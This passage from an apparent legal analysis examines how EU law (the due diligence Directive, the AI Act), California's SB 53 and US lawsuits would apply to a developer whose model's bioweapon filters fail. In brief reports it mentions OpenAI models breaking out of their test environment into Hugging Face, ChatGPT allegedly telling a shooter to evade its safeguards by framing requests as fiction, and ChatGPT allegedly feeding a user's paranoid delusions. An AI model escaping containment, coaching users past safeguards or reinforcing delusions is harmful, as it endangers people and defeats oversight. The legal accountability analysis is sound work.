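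It is less clear whether the Directive could ever oblige D to withdraw the model. The last-resort rules concern business partners and do not mention a company's own products. A complainant would rely on the duty to make "necessary modifications" to the company's business plan, strategies and operations, a duty wide enough to include delaying a launch. The US standards institute NIST, whose voluntary framework Barrett and colleagues quote, advises companies to stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present until they can manage those risks sufficiently. A European court would probably be willing to make D switch off a function that D can't secure, but it would need much clearer wording to make D abandon a model that is mostly useful for harmless work.

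### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

Most of these measures will be familiar from the EU's AI Act. The Act and the Directive are both dated 13 June 2024, but only the Act was written for AI, and it singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are highly capable models that could do serious damage across the EU, including through reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models.

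Companies that offer such models in the EU must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess. Two cover mass-casualty misuse, one through chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other through large-scale cyberattacks. The others are loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and check before release whether a model stays within that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined.

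This avoids the ranking problem. A signatory has to deal with biological weapons whatever else it finds, and can't postpone the work because a privacy breach is 200 times as likely. The Act still defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so the company may conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, but only after assessing it.

The AI Act is also much further along than the Directive. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct problems, according to the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million. The EU has postponed the Act's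 rules on "high-risk" systems, such as AI embedded in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the delay doesn't apply to D's duties on general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission's power to order a recall settles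 the question that the Directive leaves open.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, instead sets numerical thresholds. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the Act, such as the model giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon.

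The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. D earns enough to qualify, so whether these duties apply to it would depend on how many operations its model's training took.

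Under SB 53, a developer can contribute to a user's attack and must plan for that contribution. A complainant would have to argue both points under the Directive. The hypothetical attack that kills 10,000 people is far above SB 53's threshold, and it doesn't have to be ranked against the supplier and privacy problems because SB 53 doesn't cover them.

In other respects it is narrower. An attack that kills 40 people and injures nobody else falls below the threshold, while one death can be enough under the Directive. D might also argue that helping amateurs is not "expert-level" help. The definition covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so it may exclude an attack on a water supply in which a user directs each step. SB 53 mainly requires developers to make disclosures and do what they say they will do, so a developer largely decides for itself what its plan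 requires.

### When the Directive conflicts with another EU law

Article 1(3) of the Directive governs conflicts between the Directive and other EU laws, such as the AI Act. If the other law has the same objectives and more extensive or more specific obligations, it prevails, but only "to the extent of the conflict".

The legislators gave three examples of such laws in the recitals, on conflict minerals, batteries and deforestation. The AI Act is not among them. This doesn't exclude it, since they are only examples, but all three set their own due diligence rules for particular goods, and the AI Act does not do this in the same way.

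D's lawyers would say that the AI Act also protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and is more specific about AI. Both points are reasonable, but the lawyers would still have to find a conflict between the two laws. If both laws require D to test its model, D can test it once and use the results for both. If one requires more frequent reviews, D can follow that timetable and satisfy both.

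A true conflict would arise if, for example, an AI law forbade D from disclosing certain test results and the Directive required D to show them to the people it consulted. D would then keep the results secret and carry out the rest of its due diligence. SB 53 can't displace the Directive in this way, because Article 1(3) applies only to EU laws.

### Whether the right-to-life duty is redundant

D's position supports a strong argument that the duty is redundant. If D sells a large general-purpose model in the EU, the AI Act already requires it to test for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks. Applying the Act doesn't require settling whether a company can "abuse" the right to life, whether product use counts, or how to rank a rare disaster against other risks. The Act is also already enforceable, unlike the national rules under the Directive. The AI Office employs people to evaluate models,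 while a national due diligence authority may know far more about industries such as garment manufacturing than about AI. A second set of duties could also lead to contradictory instructions, and would conflict with the 2026 amendment's aim of simplification.

Supporters of the duty would point to cases that the AI Act misses. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so its duties on general-purpose models would not normally apply if D sold a new and more dangerous model only in Asia. The Directive would still require D to examine its own operations, including those outside Europe, for as long as its EU turnover stayed above the threshold. This duty would apply whether or not the victims were European.

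The Directive also applies according to the size of the company, not the computing power used to train a model. A large company might train a small model specifically on biology, and that model could be dangerous well below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission could designate such a model under the AI Act if it was general-purpose and capable enough, but the Commission would first have to find out about the model. A large cloud company that switched off a filter would also have its own duties under the Directive, even if the AI Act placed the main responsibility on D.

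The AI Office's limited capacity is another reason not to rely on it alone. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reported. The EU would not have learned of it any sooner under a due diligence duty, but the company would have the first responsibility for finding such problems and wouldn't have to wait for an official to ask.

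Most of these gaps do not arise in D's case. D sells its model in Europe. If the model counts as a systemic-risk model under the AI Act and D kept selling access while its safeguards failed, D would face action from the AI Office well before July 2029. The right-to-life duty would add most if D kept its riskiest model out of the EU, or if the danger came from a smaller model that the AI Office had not designated.

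## Bringing a complaint or claim

A person who fears that D's model could help somebody start an epidemic can complain to D, to a public authority or to a court. The Directive's own routes will be available only from July 2029, when the national rules start to apply. The routes differ in who may use them, what that person must show and what the result can be.

### Complaining to the company

Article 14 requires D to run a complaints procedure for people with "legitimate concerns" about actual or potential adverse impacts. Complainants do not have to prove a breach. People and organisations may complain if they suffer such an impact or have "reasonable grounds to believe that they might be affected". Trade unions may complain on behalf of people who work in the chain of activities. Civil society groups may complain in their own name only about environmental harm, in a field they know. A charity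 that works on pandemics can therefore complain about D only as the representative of somebody who might catch the disease.

An engineered disease could affect anyone, since it would not stay in one place. D could argue that a risk to everyone does not give everyone the right to complain, citing *Carvalho* (2021), in which the EU's Court of Justice dismissed a case brought by families who wanted stricter EU climate targets. The Court held that being affected by climate change did not single the families out, because it affects everybody in some way. D could add that the restriction on civil society groups would be pointless if a group could represent any person on earth.

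But *Carvalho* applied a treaty rule that lets people challenge EU legislation only if it concerns them individually, and Article 14 has no such condition. It would be odd if D had to answer a complaint about a danger to one village but could ignore a danger to a whole continent. The special rule for environmental groups would still serve a purpose, because a river, unlike a person at risk from a disease, can't complain for itself. Everyone therefore probably has standing, but each complainant needs reasons beyond a general fear of AI for thinking that D's model in particular is dangerous. Published tests of comparable models would help.

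D must tell complainants why it considers their complaint founded or unfounded. If the possible harm is severe, they can also meet D's representatives "at an appropriate level". If a complaint is well-founded, the impact counts as identified under Article 8, so D must take appropriate measures and can no longer say that its scoping exercise missed the danger.

D decides first whether a complaint is well-founded, and has an interest in rejecting it. An authority could later disagree with D, because the legal effect depends on whether the complaint "is well-founded", not on whether D accepts it. The complaint would still fail on the narrow reading of "abuse".

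The charity can also submit a notification in its own name, because D must accept notifications, including anonymous ones, from anybody with information or concerns. D owes the sender no explanation, and a notification does not automatically make the impact count as identified. But it leaves a dated warning in D's files, which would matter if D later claimed nobody had told it.

### Going to a supervisory authority

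Nobody has to complain to D before going to a public authority. Article 26 lets any person or organisation submit a "substantiated concern" if they have reasons, based on "objective circumstances", to believe that a company is breaking the national rules. They don't have to be at risk themselves, so the charity or a rival developer could act in its own name.

The concern can go to any national supervisory authority, which must pass it to the responsible one. For a US company, this is the authority of the country where it has a branch. If it has no branch, or branches in several countries, it is the authority of the country where it earns most of its EU turnover. If D's only branch were in Dublin and the charity filed its concern in Madrid, the Spanish authority would have to pass it to the Irish one.

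An outsider may struggle to find objective evidence about secret tests, but D's own testers have it. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the national due diligence laws. A tester in D's Dublin branch could rely on this protection more easily than a colleague in California, whose employment contract is probably under US law.

The authority can demand information from D and investigate, whether or not anyone outside has raised a concern. It can also carry out inspections, but the Directive's arrangements for inspections abroad cover only other EU countries. To get files held at D's American headquarters, the authority would have to rely on its power to demand them and on the representative that D must appoint in the EU.

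The authority must tell whoever raised the concern what it concluded and why. If it does nothing, a person with a "legitimate interest" under national law can ask a court or another independent body to review the failure to act. Some national courts may find that a member of the public who faces the same risk as everyone else has no such interest. The charity might then be able to raise a concern but not to challenge the result.

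If the authority finds a breach, it must first give D a suitable period to remedy it, where that is possible. It can order D to stop the breach and not repeat it. This could mean repairing the filters or closing the riskiest functions to customers D has not vetted.

The authority can also adopt interim measures where there is "an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". Mass deaths are plainly severe and irreparable, so the parties would argue about whether the risk is imminent. D could say that it knows of no planned attack. The charity would reply that the filters are failing now, and that D may get no further warning before somebody exploits them. An authority would find it easier to justify a temporary block on advanced biology answers than a shutdown of the whole model, because a block would disrupt D and its harmless users much less.

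Fines cannot exceed 3% of worldwide turnover. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I*, the 2024 text instead required countries to set a cap of at least 5%. If D's worldwide turnover were EUR 10 billion, an invented figure, its maximum fine would be EUR 300 million.

When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, what harm resulted, what the company did to repair it and how much money the company gained or saved. If no attack has happened yet, nobody has died, so the fine would probably be well below the limit. D's income from selling full access while it knew about the faulty filters would increase the fine. The authority must publish its decision on penalties, which could later help victims who sue.

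### Claiming damages

The 2024 text made a company liable for damage if it intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or end an adverse impact. The 2026 amendment deleted that rule, so each member state decides whether a breach of the due diligence duties can lead to compensation.

The remaining EU rules give a victim only limited help. If national law makes D liable for failing to meet its due diligence duties, the victim has a right to full compensation but not punitive damages. Victims must have at least five years to sue, and the cost of going to court must not be prohibitive. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order D to hand over specific evidence, including confidential test results.

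Whether D is liable could depend on the country. German law allows compensation for the breach of a statute meant to protect the victim, so a German court would have to decide whether the new due diligence law is such a statute. Germany's 2021 supply chain act expressly rules out liability for breaching the duties it imposes. French law has a broad rule that a person whose fault causes damage must repair it, so a French judge could more easily treat poor due diligence as a fault.

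The amendment also removed a rule that would have made EU courts apply the Directive's liability provisions even when foreign law governed the claim. These courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurs. If D's user attacked a city in Brazil, a European judge might therefore have to decide the families' claim under Brazilian law, which contains no duty based on the Directive.

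Victims could also bring a claim under the EU's 2024 law on defective products, which does not require them to prove fault or an "abuse" of the right to life. The law covers software and allows claims for death and injury. A producer's liability is not reduced if the act of a third party, such as the attacker, contributed to the damage. Claimants would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the deaths.

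Article 12 is another possible source of compensation. A company that "caused or jointly caused" an actual adverse impact must provide remediation, which can include money, and an authority can order it to do so where appropriate. The Directive explains joint causation only in terms of subsidiaries and business partners, which again makes it difficult to apply to a stranger's crime. But if an authority accepted that D's own conduct was the abuse, it might order D to compensate the families, even in a country that gave them no right to sue. D would owe compensation in proportion to its part in the harm.

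### Proving causation through a crime

In a damages claim, the families would have to connect D's breach to the deaths, and showing that the attacker used the model wouldn't be enough. Since D's fault lies in its unreliable filters, the question is what would have happened if the filters had worked. The attacker might have given up, found the same facts in a textbook or switched to a competitor's model.

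Suppose that 100 similar people attempt an attack. Ten would succeed without the help that the filters should have blocked, and 14 succeed with it. D's failure has made success 1.4 times as likely, but only four of the 14 successful attacks, or 29%, needed the extra help. In a court that asks whether the breach more likely than not caused the deaths, the families would lose all 14 cases unless they had better evidence about the particular attacker. Without that evidence, they would have to show that the help at least doubled the chance of success.

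The 1.4 estimate comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested laboratory tasks, not attacks. At the top of the estimate's range, 2.62, about 62% of successes would have needed the model's help, and the families would win. Evidence about the attacker could matter more than any such average. If his chat history showed that he had been stuck for weeks until the model found his mistake, a judge would have good reason to ignore the 29%.

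Many continental courts require more certainty than "more likely than not". But French courts sometimes compensate people for a lost chance in proportion to its size, so the families could recover part of their loss.

Even if the attack would have failed without D's help, D can argue that the attacker's free choice to kill broke the legal connection. The families would reply that filters against biological weapons exist to stop exactly that crime.

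A claimant who sues before an attack does not have to prove what caused it, but has no damage to be compensated for. The remaining remedy is an injunction, a court order requiring D to act or to stop. The amended Directive still requires that claimants be able to seek one, including through fast proceedings. But this requirement is in the article on civil liability, so a court could decide that only people who have already suffered damage are "claimants". Someone who merely lives within reach of a possible epidemic would then have to rely on ordinary national law.

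A case in San Francisco shows when a judge will act early. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, who had just left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for several weeks and to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little more of it. The case involved a known user, a known potential victim and a simple measure, but a claimant who wanted D to rebuild its filters could offer none of these.

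### US lawsuits over violence and chatbots

American courts already face claims that a chatbot helped or encouraged a killer. These cases rest on US law, mainly negligence and product liability, and involve attacks with guns and fists, not epidemics. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

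The largest group of claims concerns the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. The province has also sued. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports its allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about her conversations.

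OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, but she opened another. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a magazine report that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fiction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

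OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens a particular person, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs blame an update in autumn 2025 for making violent content easier to get. OpenAI answers that she disliked the new version and used ChatGPT over 90% less afterwards. If that is right, the link between the update and the shooting is weaker, but her reduced use is little evidence of what she had learned before then.

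OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in Canada. In its motions, it stresses the role of "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools", as quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports that much of the evidence on causation is also in Canada, beyond the reach of a Californian court's orders. The argument concerns where to hold the trial, but it also previews the defence that many other people and institutions could have prevented the deaths. D could make the same argument about a laboratory that sold the attacker materials.

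On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs. She allowed narrow redactions, including for "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. Her ruling did not address liability. The province had earlier complained that OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Victims of D's user would also need logs that only D holds, and there would be the same reason to keep dangerous instructions out of public files.

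In Florida, OpenAI is defending itself over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be stronger for D, which had no warning about its user, than for OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had flagged the account. A widow who says ChatGPT helped to plan the Florida attack must also overcome the constitutional protection of free speech, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* explains.

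Two more suits follow the death of Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her, according to Fortune (2025). According to the complaint in the other suit, quoted by Courthouse News, the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. On this account, the chatbot was the source of his wish to kill. D's user already has that wish and gets only technical help, so the families in D's case would argue that the help gave the user the ability to kill rather than the motive.

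In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the Soelberg suits because the parallel case in state court would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The decision therefore did not settle whether ChatGPT had caused the killing.

Suicide cases give a little more guidance. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the free speech defence. The ruling meant only that the claims deserved a closer look. In another case, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a 16-year-old's death and says he had had suicidal thoughts for years. An AI company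 could make the same argument about a killer's history.

California's test of causation is fairly generous to claimants. The defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a 1991 decision of the state's supreme court for this rule. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, but the claim normally fails if the same harm would have happened anyway, so the problem of the 14 attacks would arise in California too.

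American states have also gone to court. Florida's attorney general brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight more states filed in October. The nearest European equivalent would be action by a supervisory authority, which could penalise D for poor due diligence without proving that it caused a particular death.

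### Routes open before 2029

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises have their own complaints system. Each government that supports the Guidelines runs a national contact point, an office that hears complaints about companies, usually over problems that arose in its country. A charity can complain in its own name without being a victim, but it must explain its interest and support its claims. The office offers mediation and publishes a statement at the end, often with recommendations. It can't fine a company or award damages, and the company can refuse to take part.

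In 2015 the British contact point criticised Gamma International, a seller of surveillance software, for its poor human rights policies and checks, even though it could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain's government, the alleged misuser. A complaint about D could likewise succeed because its precautions were inadequate, without proof of an attack, and the published statement would be useful evidence later.

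The other option is to claim that a state has failed to regulate developers like D. Under a separate protocol to the Covenant, people can complain to the Human Rights Committee about states that have accepted the procedure. All EU countries have accepted it, but the United States has not. Complainants must be victims and must normally have tried the national courts first. A finding in their favour would not bind the state.

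The victim rule is a serious obstacle to complaints brought before an attack. In *E.W. v Netherlands* (1993), more than 6,500 people complained that a plan to station nuclear cruise missiles in their country violated their right to life. The Committee rejected the complaint because the complainants faced neither an existing nor an imminent violation. Three years later it rejected a complaint from residents of French Polynesia about French nuclear tests. Both groups feared mass death from a technology that their government had allowed or used, and both were closer to a known source of danger than most of D's potential victims. Under General Comment 36, a state can breach Article 6 before anybody dies, but a complainant must still qualify as a victim.

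The European Court of Human Rights has a similar rule. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women could not sue individually over climate change because they had not shown that it affected them intensely enough. The Court did allow an association of older women to sue, and the association won. This exception for associations would suit a risk to everyone, but the Court created it for climate change. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it refused to extend the exception to associations complaining about toxic waste, so a group concerned about AI would need to persuade the Court to change its approach.

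After an attack, survivors and close relatives would qualify as victims. They would have to use the national courts first, then apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final decision. An EU government would defend itself by pointing to the AI Act. The applicants would have to show that the government knew the Act was not working, or that it had failed to do its own part in enforcing it. If they won, the state would have to pay any compensation the Court awarded, and D would owe nothing under the judgment.

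### Developer D before and after an attack

| Route | Before an attack | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to D | Probably open to anyone at risk | Open to survivors and bereaved relatives |
| Concern to an authority | Open to anyone, and could lead to repairs or a temporary block | Could also lead to a larger fine and perhaps remediation |
| Civil claim against D | At most an injunction | Damages, if national law allows them and the families prove causation |
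| OECD contact point | Mediation and a public statement | The same |
| Claim against a state | Likely to fail on victim status | Possible after the national courts |

Before the attack, the charity should go directly to the supervisory authority. It can act in its own name there, doesn't have to prove that anyone will die, and can ask for the most useful remedy, repairing the filters. A complaint to D at the same time would create a record. If one of D's testers also reported the failed tests, the authority would have strong grounds to demand the files.

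The case for an interim measure would be much stronger if D's monitoring had flagged a user who was planning an attack and D had done nothing, because the danger would then be imminent under almost any definition. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make a similar accusation against OpenAI. The Directive does not expressly require a company to call the police, but an authority could treat warning the police as an appropriate measure against a specific threat.

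After the attack, the families' chances of winning damages would depend heavily on the user's chat logs and D's test results. D must keep its due diligence records for at least five years, and longer if proceedings are under way when that period ends. If the attack came six years after the tests and nobody had started proceedings, D might have lawfully deleted the results before the families' time limit for suing began to run.
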